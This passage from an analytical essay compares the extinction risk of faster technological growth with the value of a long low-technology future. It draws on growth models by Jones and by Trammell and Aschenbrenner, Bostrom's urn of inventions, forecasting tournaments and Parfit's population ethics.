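Even for a society already on the mountain, the result depends on everything speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which some protections, perhaps policies or institutions that take decades to mature, improve with time regardless of technology. Let the hazard at time t be A × x, where A is the level of technology and x = 1/(1 + t)² falls as these protections improve.

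If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard is (1 + t)^(−1.5). This adds up to 2 over all time, so the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard is (1 + t)^(−0.5), which adds up to infinity, so the society is certain to perish. Faster progress lowers the chance of survival here because dangerous inventions arrive before people are ready for them.

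The result also covers only state risk. For transition risk, the danger of the step itself, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk whether it happens alone or alongside others, so the total risk of reaching a given level is the same at any speed. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, so faster development raises the total risk. If ζ is below 1, faster development lowers it.

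Complete stagnation avoids transition risk in all three cases, so a society that also faces state risk has to balance the two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude, in a passage of their 2025 paper that 2PM quotes, that the safest growth rate may then be finite, but is above zero if there is any state risk. That conclusion depends on measuring safety by the chance of surviving forever. By that measure, even a hazard of one in a billion a year makes eventual extinction certain under stagnation, although few people would worry about a hazard that small.

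Charles Jones studied a pure case of transition risk in *Life and Growth* (2016), using what he called the "Russian roulette" model. In the model, growth consists of new ideas, and each proportional advance in technology carries the same chance of killing everyone. Society decides when to stop advancing.

The answer depends on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility and write as γ. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so each advance brings a smaller benefit while putting just as much at stake. The society should then grow to a certain level and stop. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's notation, that level is

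[(δ + γ − 1)/δ]^(1/(γ − 1)),

where δ sets the risk per advance and 1 is the level of consumption at which life is only just worth living. With γ at 2, this simplifies to 1 + 1/δ. If δ is 0.01, each doubling of technology carries a risk of about 0.7%, and the society should stop when it is 101 times as rich as the bare minimum. If δ is 0.1, each doubling carries a risk of about 7%, and it should stop at 11 times the minimum.

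Under Jones's model, a society should therefore stop at some point, but usually only once its living standard is far above the minimum. A society at just twice the minimum should stop there only if δ is at least 1, which means that the next doubling would carry at least a 50% chance of extinction.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but people cannot put a ball back once they see its color.

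Bostrom thinks the good record so far is due more to luck than to care. Physicists did not know in advance that nuclear weapons would be so hard to make, and he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb at home from common materials. Governments could hardly have banned the ingredients, and among billions of people a few would have used such a bomb.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing terrible things, no authority can solve the worst problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives. Much stronger policing and global government might therefore let civilization survive a "black ball," his term for a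 technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, but they would reduce freedom. The death of 15% of the world's population would count as devastation by Bostrom's definition, so a black ball would not necessarily cause human extinction.

If each invention drawn from the urn has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being black, the chance of drawing at least one black ball passes 50% after about 700 inventions. That chance keeps rising toward certainty with further inventions, so a society that wants to last a million years would have to stop inventing.

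The calculation treats every ball as separate, but one invention can change how dangerous another is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that vaccines make people less vulnerable to plagues, and that advances in game theory may make nuclear war less likely. An engineered virus that would be a black ball today might be a gray one in a world that can produce a vaccine within days. Suppose the chance of a black ball starts at 1 in 1,000 and each invention lowers it by 1% of its current value. The chances then never add up to more than 0.1, however long people keep drawing, and the society has a 90% chance of never drawing a black ball. If each invention lowers the chance by only 0.1% of its current value, the total is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%.

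Bostrom recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that this could work for long. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Clancy (2024) quotes his 1955 remark that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs." Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques lay too close together, and that attempts to keep them apart had succeeded for perhaps five years at best.

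A low-technology state would avoid discovering the urn's black balls, the technologies that could cause extinction. But nobody knows how many of them remain or how quickly the white balls, the beneficial technologies, would protect against them, and a society would need to know both to estimate the risk from further progress.

### Whether the time of perils ends

The philosopher David Thorstad examined the case that the danger will end in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). People who worry about extinction often believe both that the risk this century is high and that preventing extinction would secure an enormous future. Thorstad showed that these views are hard to reconcile if the risk stays high. At a constant 20% per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries after this one. The future is enormous only if the risk drops soon and by a very large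 factor.

Thorstad found the reasons for expecting such a drop in risk weak. He argued that settling other planets would take a long time and might not stop the worst man-made dangers. An earlier version of Aschenbrenner's model predicted that growth would eventually bring safety, but it assumed that rising consumption drives the risk. Thorstad objected that this assumption fits climate change better than engineered viruses or AI, which become dangerous because of what people know how to make, however much they consume.

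Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that others had mostly asserted the time of perils without a strong defense. They argue that safety is a luxury that richer societies choose to buy. In their second model, a planner lets people keep a share x of possible consumption each year and spends the rest on safety. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology, so new technology always makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same.

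A poor society gives up no consumption for safety, because extra consumption matters a lot to poor people and the future they would be protecting is still modest. As the society gets richer, another unit of consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so at some point the planner starts giving up consumption for safety. The hazard rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve," after a curve that economists use for pollution, which often gets worse as a country industrializes and better once it is rich.

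This happens only if β is larger than α and γ is above 1. The first condition means that a society could lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. If even that were not enough, catastrophe would be unavoidable. If the second condition fails, extra consumption stays so attractive that the hazard never falls fast enough, and the chance of lasting survival is zero.

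Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with growth of 2% a year, a γ of 1.5 and a current hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by roughly 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast. A society starting from a pre-industrial level would also face the part of the curve that the modern world has already survived, so its chance would be about 62%.

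There is some evidence that people buy more safety as they get richer. Clancy, following Jones, notes that health care has taken a growing share of both spending and research, and that the cost of complying with safety and environmental rules in the United States has risen sharply since 1970. But most of this money protects the people who pay for it, or at least their own country. Protection against extinction benefits everyone on Earth, so each country has a reason to let others pay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that lack of coordination could keep the hazard from falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that poor policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of faster growth, and cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that present policy is far from the best available. Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion, well spent over a decade, would reduce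 the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less.

The luxury argument therefore shows how the danger could end if a planner acted for the whole world, but it gives less reason to think the danger will end.

How confident does a society need to be? In the standing example, suppose that the time of perils hypothesis is true with probability q. If it is true, the society has a 62% chance of reaching a million good years. If it is false, the hazard stays at 0.1% a year and the society lasts 1,000 years on average. The gamble then has a higher expected value than the low-technology state if

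q × 0.62 × 5 × 10¹⁶ + (1 − q) × 5 × 10¹³ > 5 × 10¹⁴,

which requires q to be above about 1.5%. Thorstad could be right that the evidence is thin, and the sum would still favor the gamble. For someone who ignores population size, however, q has to be above about 32%, and thin evidence may not be enough.

### A year without science

Clancy used forecasts to estimate whether the benefits of science outweigh its dangers. He asked what would happen if all science stopped for one year. His main worry is synthetic biology, which may soon let small groups design viruses deadlier than any in nature. A pause would delay that capability by a year, so everyone would be exposed to it for one year less.

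Clancy estimates that the pause would also lower incomes by 0.25% in every later year and delay progress in health by about seven months. These losses would appear only after about 74 years, because discoveries take about 20 years to become technologies and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help to predict the effects of a pause.

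On these assumptions, science is worth continuing if the new dangers raise the average person's risk of death by less than about 0.13% to 0.15% a year. This threshold is higher than the 0.1% that COVID-19 added in 2021.

To estimate the actual risk, Clancy used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, people with a good record of forecasting short-term questions, and the rest were experts on the subjects. They argued online, typically for dozens of hours, and revised their forecasts. Clancy calculated yearly risks from their answers. The last two rows of the table apply his extinction figures to the standing example, assuming that those risks continue after success and that nothing else could end that success.

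| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of death per person per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Extinction risk per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Average length of success within the million years | 499,000 years | 4,375 years |
| Break-even risk | 98% | none: worse than L even if success is certain |

Both the experts and the superforecasters put the added risk of death well below the level that would justify a pause. Extinction changes the answer because it also destroys the future that would have followed. With the experts' figures, Clancy finds that a pause is better if that future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the present world's welfare, which many people would accept. With the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is roughly 20,000 to 90,000 years. The successful society in the standing example would be worth far more than either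 threshold, so a pause would be better on both sets of forecasts. However, a permanent halt would give up all of that future, whereas a year's pause gives up almost none of it.

Clancy favors the superforecasters, at odds of about three to one. Forecasters who were better at predicting what others would say gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by that measure put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the bottom fifth. The people most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, which suggests a general pessimism. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and only 14 of the forecasters were biosecurity experts.

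He also thinks a pause may come too late to prevent the danger, since the necessary discoveries may already be published, and that faster science might bring protection sooner. From these judgments, he estimates about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He declines to multiply that 6% by the value of everything that would be lost, because he distrusts models so far from past experience. His caution is understandable, but it leaves the main question here unanswered, since a 6% chance of a large enough loss could outweigh all the benefits.

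Both groups expected the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity to fall after 2050, even if the world otherwise stays recognizable. The superforecasters expected it to fall from 0.06% to 0.05%, and the experts from 0.41% to 0.13%. This gives the time of perils hypothesis some support. But if the experts' extinction hazard fell by the same proportion, it would still be about 1 in 14,000 a year, and the break-even risk in the standing example would be only about 28%.

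## Adding up a long future of poor lives

If we multiply the number of people by their welfare and by the number of years, a million years of modest village life comes out better than 1,000 years of success. Some people will accept this, but others will think that no number of modest years could make up for losing an age of excellent ones, and that multiplying must be the wrong way to compare them.

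### A century of ecstasy or an endless drab life

Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, raised the problem with a single person who can either live another 100 years of extremely high quality or live forever with a life that is always barely worth living. Parfit called these futures the Century of Ecstasy and the Drab Eternity. Nothing bad ever happens in the Drab Eternity, but the only good things in it are potatoes and muzak, the bland recorded music that shops play. If a day of ecstasy is worth 1,000 drab days, the drab life adds up to more after 100,000 years. Parfit still preferred the century because he thought it was better in kind, so that no number of drab days could match it.

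Roger Crisp (1997), in a guidebook to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, told a similar story about a soul waiting in heaven to be born. An angel offers it the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will have a cheerful, successful life and die at 77. The oyster will feel only mild pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath, but the angel will make its life as long as the soul likes. Crisp used the story to challenge Jeremy Bentham, who measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. The oyster's pleasure never fades, so on Bentham's measure a long enough oyster life must be better than Haydn's. Mill replied to Bentham that some pleasures are higher than others, meaning that people who know both would not give up the higher one for any quantity of the lower.

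A low-technology future differs importantly from a drab eternal life because no one has to live through all of it. Its million years consist of about 17 trillion separate lives, and each person experiences the world for the first time. Someone who gives up endless drab days for a better century has both the loss and the gain within one life. It is harder to claim that the lives of people born in the 900,000th year add nothing because so many similar people lived before them. So preferring Haydn's life to the oyster's does not settle how to compare whole futures.

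### The Repugnant Conclusion over time

Parfit named the version for whole populations the Repugnant Conclusion. It is the claim that, for any ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger number of people whose existence would be better, even though their lives are barely worth living. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* defines a population as a finite set of lives in a possible world, so its members can live thousands of years apart, although most people picture them all alive at once.

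Parfit thought nobody could face the choice in practice, because the world lacks the resources for so many people. Spreading the lives over time removes that obstacle. Suppose 500 million people each have a welfare of 0.001 a year. They add 500,000 a year to the total, and after 100 million years their total overtakes that of a successful society that lasts 1,000 years. Plants may survive on Earth for at least 900 million years. People would probably go extinct from natural causes first, but they need not run out of food or land.

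Spreading the lives out over time may also change how people react to the conclusion. The blog post *Is it repugnant?* compares a short future of idle bliss with an indefinitely long one in which far more people have lives that are slightly good on balance, and asks how crazy it would be to prefer the long one. A related post, *Mediocre masses are not what's repugnant*, considers whether duration matters and whether people object less to low average welfare than to losing hope of anything better. A society that permanently gives up progress also gives up much of that hope, even if its average welfare is respectable.

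Parfit also found a strong argument for the conclusion he disliked, the Mere Addition Paradox, which applies to periods of history as well as groups of people. Suppose everyone has a welfare of 5 for 1,000 years, and then a second 1,000 years is added with as many people at a welfare of 1. The added people have good lives and their existence harms nobody, so it is hard to call the longer history worse. Suppose next that the earlier people use less and leave more behind, so everyone in both periods has 3.5. The earlier people lose 1.5 each, the later people gain 2.5 each, and welfare is more equal, which looks like an improvement. Two thousand years at 3.5 are then no worse than 1,000 years at 5. Repeating these steps, with each new period added at a lower welfare, leads to the conclusion that an immensely long history of lives barely worth living is no worse than the original 1,000 years.

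Philosophers have looked hard for a faulty step in the argument for the repugnant conclusion. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that formal proofs have shown that avoiding the conclusion requires giving up some other principle. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, argue that it is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal, not only for theories that add up welfare and consider nothing else.

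The views below count future people as well as present ones, but differ over how to combine the value of their lives. A later section considers the view that only people who already exist count.

### The total view

If person i has lifetime welfare wᵢ and n people ever live, the total view gives a future the value

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

The running example already uses this sum, so the break-even risk stays at 99%. The view counts a good life equally whenever it occurs. It also lets a society compare two futures without knowing how people it can't affect have fared, because their lives add the same amount to both totals. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call this property separability.

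The Repugnant Conclusion is the view's worst implication, and some philosophers accept it. They suspect that people's intuitions about it are unreliable because nobody can picture billions of lives. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 scholars jointly argued that implying the conclusion is not enough reason to reject a theory.

The conclusion matters less to the gamble on progress than its fame suggests. When both societies last a million years, a successful gamble produces more people and better lives than the villages do. Quantity and quality conflict only when the successful society lasts less than 10,000 years and the total view ranks the villages above a much richer society. Someone who finds that ranking absurd should accept more risk than the total view allows, at least in those cases.

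On the total view, knowledge adds value only if it makes lives better. A thousand centuries without discoveries are worth a thousand times as much as one such century.

### The average view

The average view divides the total by the number of people:

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n.

Adding drab lives cannot raise the average above that of an excellent population, so the average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. In the running example, the average per year of life is 1 in the stable state and 5 after success, so if extinction counts as zero, the break-even risk is 80%. Averaging over whole lifetimes would widen the gap if people also lived longer after success. Comparing 30 years at 1 with 80 years at 5 gives a break-even risk of 92.5%.

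The break-even risk is 80% whether success lasts a million years or a thousand, so the long-run hazard rate no longer matters. The person in earlier sections who cared how well people live, but not how many there are, instead averages welfare within each year and then adds up the years. This method also gives a break-even risk of 80% when both societies last equally long, but it brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, because a million years at an average welfare of 0.001 add up to 1,000, which is more than the 500 from a century at 5.

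The average view also has strange consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists two. A world with one person would be better than a world with any number of people whose lives are very good but slightly worse than that person's. And a world with one tortured person would be worse than a world with millions of people tortured very slightly less.

Averaging raises another difficulty for this choice, because an average over nobody is undefined rather than zero. Tarsney and Thomas set empty worlds aside for that reason. One remedy is to average over everyone who ever lives, so that extinction leaves the average of the past. Suppose the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far had a welfare of 1, like the villagers. The average over all of history is then 1 whether everyone dies tomorrow or the villages carry on for a million years. Staying is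 no better than extinction, so the break-even risk is 100%. If past lives averaged 0.5, extinction would be worse than staying and the break-even risk would be 89%.

Counting animals changes the answer again. Tarsney and Thomas suppose, conservatively, that 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out and that each lived about ten years. That gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past lives, thousands of times more than in either human future. They prove that when the fixed background population is large enough, the average view ranks futures by adding up how far each new life's welfare exceeds the background average. If small animals with short lives have average welfare close to zero, as Tarsney and Thomas find plausible, the average view ranks futures almost exactly as the total view does, and the break-even risk returns to 99%.

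Someone who judges outcomes by average welfare could count only people in the future. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the aim of making the whole world better, and that people who share the view but live at different dates can then work against each other. The reply is good, but accepting it means counting the past as well, so the answer depends on the welfare of prehistoric animals such as mice.

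Thomas Hurka proposed a compromise in which each extra person matters less as the population grows, so Noah had a stronger reason to have children after the Flood than people have today. On this view, value is average welfare multiplied by a function of population size that rises toward a ceiling. If the function levels off before 17 trillion lives, the result is close to the average view's. But few people think that terrible lives should also count for less as they become more numerous. If good lives have a ceiling and terrible ones have none, even a happy society with one miserable person in a million becomes bad overall once it has lasted long enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. A pre-industrial society, with its rate of child death, would become bad overall much sooner.

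### Critical levels

Another approach keeps the sum but asks more of each life before it counts as an improvement. With a critical level c, the value of a future is

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c).

Setting c at zero gives the total view. With a positive c, lives barely worth living make the world worse, so no number of them can outweigh excellent ones.

With a critical level of 0.5 for each year of life, each villager contributes 0.5 a year and each person in the successful society contributes 4.5. L falls to 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and H to 4.5 × 10¹⁶, so the break-even risk rises slightly, from 99% to 99.4%. A long village history keeps its advantage at this low level, since success must still last more than about 5,600 years to be worth any risk. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) considers the general pattern, in which a large enough population just above the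 critical level outweighs a smaller population with excellent lives. Some people may not find that repugnant if the level is high enough.

But a high critical level has worse effects. At a critical level of 1, a million years of village life is worth nothing and the break-even risk is 100%. At 2, L is −5 × 10¹⁴ and the break-even risk is 101.7%, which means the society should gamble even if catastrophe is certain. On this view, it would be better for everyone to die than to continue living village lives that are good for the people living them.

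Many people take this as a reason against setting the level so high. A hundred million people with a welfare of −2, whose lives are worse than nothing, would contribute −4 × 10¹⁴ over a million years. On the same formula, that is better than 500 million villagers with lives worth living. This is an example of what philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, explain that a critical-level view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if the level is positive, and the Sadistic Conclusion only if it is zero. Anyone who chooses a positive level must therefore accept the Sadistic Conclusion, and the practical question is whether the level is high enough to affect the choice at hand.

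Philosophers usually set the critical level for a whole life rather than a year, which counts against societies where people die young. With a life expectancy of 30 and a welfare of 1 a year, the average villager's lifetime total is 30. If the critical level were 40, village life would be worse than extinction, while a person in the successful society would pass 40 by age eight. Under a lifetime critical level, unlike the total view, each child who dies young counts against the society even if another is born.

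A critical level adds no penalty for ignorance itself. But if welfare in a static society is below that level, it will stay there, and every further century will lower the total.

### Goods that outrank any amount of pleasure

The formulas above count knowledge, art and friendship only through the welfare they bring. Parfit suggested that the best creative work, experiences of beauty and relationships might have a value that no quantity of lesser goods could replace. He called this view Perfectionism. He imagined a world sliding toward the Repugnant Conclusion by losing Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, then Verona, until only muzak and potatoes remained. On this view, losing Mozart's music would make the world worse even if the change brought a large net benefit to the people affected.

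In its strictest form, the view gives each future two scores, K for the best things and W for everything else. The future with the higher K is better, and W only breaks ties. When outcomes are uncertain, the society compares expected K. If the villages contained none of the best things, the break-even risk would be 100%, since even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would outweigh a million years of ordinary contentment.

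But Parfit's examples come from before industry. Mozart died in 1791 and Haydn in 1809, and Venice is far older. Villagers can write music and love one another, and the surveys of small-scale societies suggest that their members are often satisfied with their lives. Parfit also thought the Repugnant Conclusion less repugnant if the best things survived but were thinly spread, as in a world where great music exists but most people hear it only a few times in their lives.

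Knowledge is the most obvious good that a low-technology society gives up. Such a society would never find out how old the universe is, how parents pass on their traits, or what kills its children. How much this matters depends on why knowledge is valuable. If each person's understanding has value, every generation that learns astronomy from its elders adds something, and a long static history can contain a great deal. But if all that matters is how much humanity ever discovers, a static society adds nothing, however long it lasts. Extinction would not undo discoveries already made, so on that measure alone catastrophe would be no worse than remaining static, and any risk would be acceptable. Few people could believe this, because the measure gives no weight to whether anyone is left to know anything.

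The strict ranking also needs a sharp line that is hard to find. Parfit pointed out that the quality of music declines gradually from Mozart through Haydn to muzak. Suppose some number of excellent days is better than any number of drab ones, and a series of small steps connects the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that somewhere in the series, some number of days of one quality must be better than any number of days that are only marginally worse, perhaps by a single pinprick. Crisp found a similar problem in Mill. Crisp would not trade the taste of a good cappuccino for any amount of scratching an itch, or philosophy for any amount of cappuccino, so cappuccino is the higher pleasure in one comparison and the lower in the other. Parfit admitted that Perfectionism sometimes seemed crazy to him, though he did not see how else to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

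Intellectual progress can still have value of its own without outranking everything else. Suppose the knowledge and art that success would add are worth as much as the welfare. Then H doubles, and the break-even risk rises from 99% to 99.5% on the total view and from 80% to 90% on the average view. If success lasts only 20,000 years, the break-even risk on the total view rises from 50% to 75%. This milder view seems more plausible than the strict ranking, and it can matter a lot in close cases.

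### Where zero lies

All these results depend on treating zero welfare as the point where life stops being worth living. Bossert and colleagues define a neutral life as one that is neither better nor worse for the person living it than a life with no experiences.

Moving the zero point of welfare changes the break-even risk, unlike adding the same amount to L, H and X. It changes the score of every year anyone lives, so L and H change by different amounts, while extinction stays at zero because nobody is alive to have a score. The table moves the zero point along the original scale, where the villagers are at 1 and people in the successful society are at 5. The average view here counts only future people and puts extinction at zero.

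| Zero point on the original scale | Total view, success lasts 1,000,000 years | Total view, success lasts 20,000 years | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98.3% | 17% | 67% |
| −0.5 | 98.6% | 32% | 73% |
| 0 (original example) | 99% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 72% | 89% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the total view with a long success, the zero point hardly matters as long as village life is above it, because a population 20 times larger is enough to keep the break-even risk above 95%. In the other columns it matters a lot. When success lasts 20,000 years, misplacing the zero point by half a point, on a scale nobody knows how to read precisely, moves the break-even risk from 50% to 32% or 72%.

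The phrase "muzak and potatoes" doesn't help in judging the villagers' lives either. The post *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't* warns that it may bring to mind a medieval peasant. Parfit distinguished two kinds of life barely worth living, one painless but drab, the other a mixture in which great joys just make up for great suffering. His muzak and potatoes belong to the first kind. Real pre-industrial life, which included both harvest festivals and the deaths of children, is much more like the second, and people disagree about how much joy it takes to make up for such losses.

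Some defenders of the total view, such as J. L. Mackie and Torbjörn Tännsjö, argue that a life barely worth living may be much like a normal, privileged life today. If so, the Repugnant Conclusion is easier to accept, because it describes a vast number of fairly ordinary lives. But if a comfortable modern life is only just above zero, the life of a villager who buries half of her children is probably below it. With the zero point at 1.5, a million years of village life would be worth −2.5 × 10¹⁴, and the total would keep falling for as long as the society survived.

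## Calculating the risk worth taking for higher living standards

All the totals so far depend on how far a villager's life and a rich person's life lie above zero, and no survey can settle that. But people often accept a small chance of death for money, for example by taking a dangerous job that pays more, and economists can use these choices to get some idea of what a year of life is worth to them.

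In *The AI Dilemma*, the published version of his 2023 paper, Jones (2024) used figures of this kind to ask how much extinction risk faster growth would justify. His example is an AI that does the work of inventors and raises economic growth to 10% a year, but may kill everyone. His first model keeps the population constant, so it leaves out the standing example's factor of 20 for population, and only higher living standards can justify the gamble.

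### What a year of life is worth

Let c be one person's consumption, meaning what they spend on goods and services in a year, on a scale where the present American average is 1. Utility, u(c), is the welfare they get from that year, with death at zero. Jones uses a form that is standard in his field:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ is 1.

When the curvature, γ, is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and utility has no upper limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility can never exceed ū.

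The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death. To find it, Jones uses the value of a year of life,

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

Here u′(c) is the extra welfare from one more unit of consumption. Dividing u(c) by it converts a year's welfare into money, and dividing again by c expresses that in years of consumption. A common US estimate of the value of a 40-year-old's life is $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average yearly consumption of roughly $40,000. So v(1) is about 6, which makes ū equal to 6 under log utility, 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3.

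Most of Jones's results follow from these numbers. If γ is 2, the average American has a welfare of 6 out of a maximum of 7, and infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth, so they could lose far more from a gamble on technology than they could gain.

### When to stop

In the first model, society runs the AI for T years and then switches it off. Consumption grows at rate g while the AI is on and stays constant afterwards, and each year of use carries an extinction risk δ. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Expected welfare is then proportional to

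e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where c₀ is consumption at the start. Running the AI slightly longer raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), and puts δ × u(c) at risk. Society should go on as long as the gain is larger. Dividing both sides by u′(c)c turns this into a simple rule: continue while

v(c) < g/δ.

Population size cancels out of the calculation because everyone shares equally in the gain and the danger, and the discount rate cancels because the whole future is worth a fixed multiple of one year.

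With 10% growth and a 1% risk a year, g/δ is 10, so society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. The first three columns of results below are from Jones. The last column uses the break-even formula, 1 − L/H, for the same rise in consumption.

| γ | Consumption rises by a factor of | Years of use | Risk accepted | Break-even risk for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
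| 1 (log) | 55 | 40 | 33% | 40% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 3.1% |

Under log utility, society should accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone to become 55 times richer. (For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.) But even this best possible use of the AI raises expected utility by only about 12% over refusing it. Utility rises from 6 to 10 if people survive, and the two-thirds chance of survival reduces the expected value to about 6.7.

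The log result is also fragile. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, and society should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. A small change in the value of life can reverse that answer, and nobody knows the value precisely enough to choose between the two. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, puts average American consumption at $56,000. With the same $10 million per life, v(1) is then about 4.5, and the same society should run the AI for five years and accept a 10% risk.

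### Unlimited wealth and longer lives

In the second model, growth occurs over time and the risk occurs once, at the start. A society that refuses the AI keeps growing at 2% a year. Jones discounts future welfare at an effective 2% a year, of which 1 percentage point is the death rate and the other is impatience, net of births. The table gives his break-even risks.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
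|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the row for a γ of 2, a person who stays at the upper limit of 7 forever has a future worth 7/0.02, or 350, when discounted at 2%. People actually fall short of the limit by 1/c, a gap that shrinks as they get richer. At 2% growth, the gap lowers that total by 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, to 325. At 10% growth, it lowers the total by about 8, to 342. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. Infinite wealth would close the gap and bring the total to 350, but this raises the break-even risk only to 7.1%.

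Longer lives have a much larger effect. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and lowers the effective discount rate to 1.5%. The limit is then worth 7/0.015, or 467, and the total with 10% growth is 458. The break-even risk rises to 29%, because extra life adds whole years at nearly full value, while extra consumption makes each year only slightly better. Jones describes gains in life expectancy as "in the same units" as the extinction risk. A technology that halved the death rate without raising growth would still justify a risk of about 26%.

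However, this result depends on what happens to births. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster. He answers this objection with a second example, in which the same number of people are born each year but each lives twice as long, and this justifies a risk of up to 50%. But the population doubles in that example too. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, so that the population stayed the same size as it would have been otherwise, the effective discount rate would stay at 2% and the break-even risk would return to 4.9%. Total welfare is no higher when one long life replaces two short ones. Someone choosing on behalf of people already alive would count the longer life as a gain, and so has a much stronger reason to gamble on medicine.

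Greater patience lowers the risk worth taking for higher consumption alone, but raises it if the gamble would also reduce mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points and keeps γ at 2, the break-even risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the death rate would also be halved, the same change in the discount rate raises the break-even risk from 30.4% to 91.2%.

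### A society that never grows

Jones weighs the gamble against remaining a rich society that would keep getting richer without it. A low-technology society is poor and stays poor, and both differences raise the risk worth taking. Jones did not apply his formulas to such a society, so the calculations below are this report's own unless attributed to him.

For unlimited consumption with no change in the death rate, his formula is

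p* = 1/[1 + (γ − 1)v(c₀)] × 1/[1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r],

where g₀ is growth without the gamble and r is the effective discount rate. The second factor measures how much of the prize society would get anyway by waiting. If r is close to zero, that factor is close to zero too, because a patient society that grows at all will eventually approach the upper limit in safety. If growth is zero, the factor is 1 and patience makes no difference.

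| γ | p* if the alternative grows 2% a year | p* if the alternative never grows | Consumption at which life is worth zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 100% | 100% | about $100 a year |
| 1.5 | 16.7% | 25% | $2,500 |
| 2 | 7.1% | 14.3% | $5,700 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 7.7% | $11,100 |

Ending growth therefore doubles the break-even risk when γ is 2 and triples it when γ is 3. The risks are still small because the society in the table, though it never grows, already lives as well as Americans do today.

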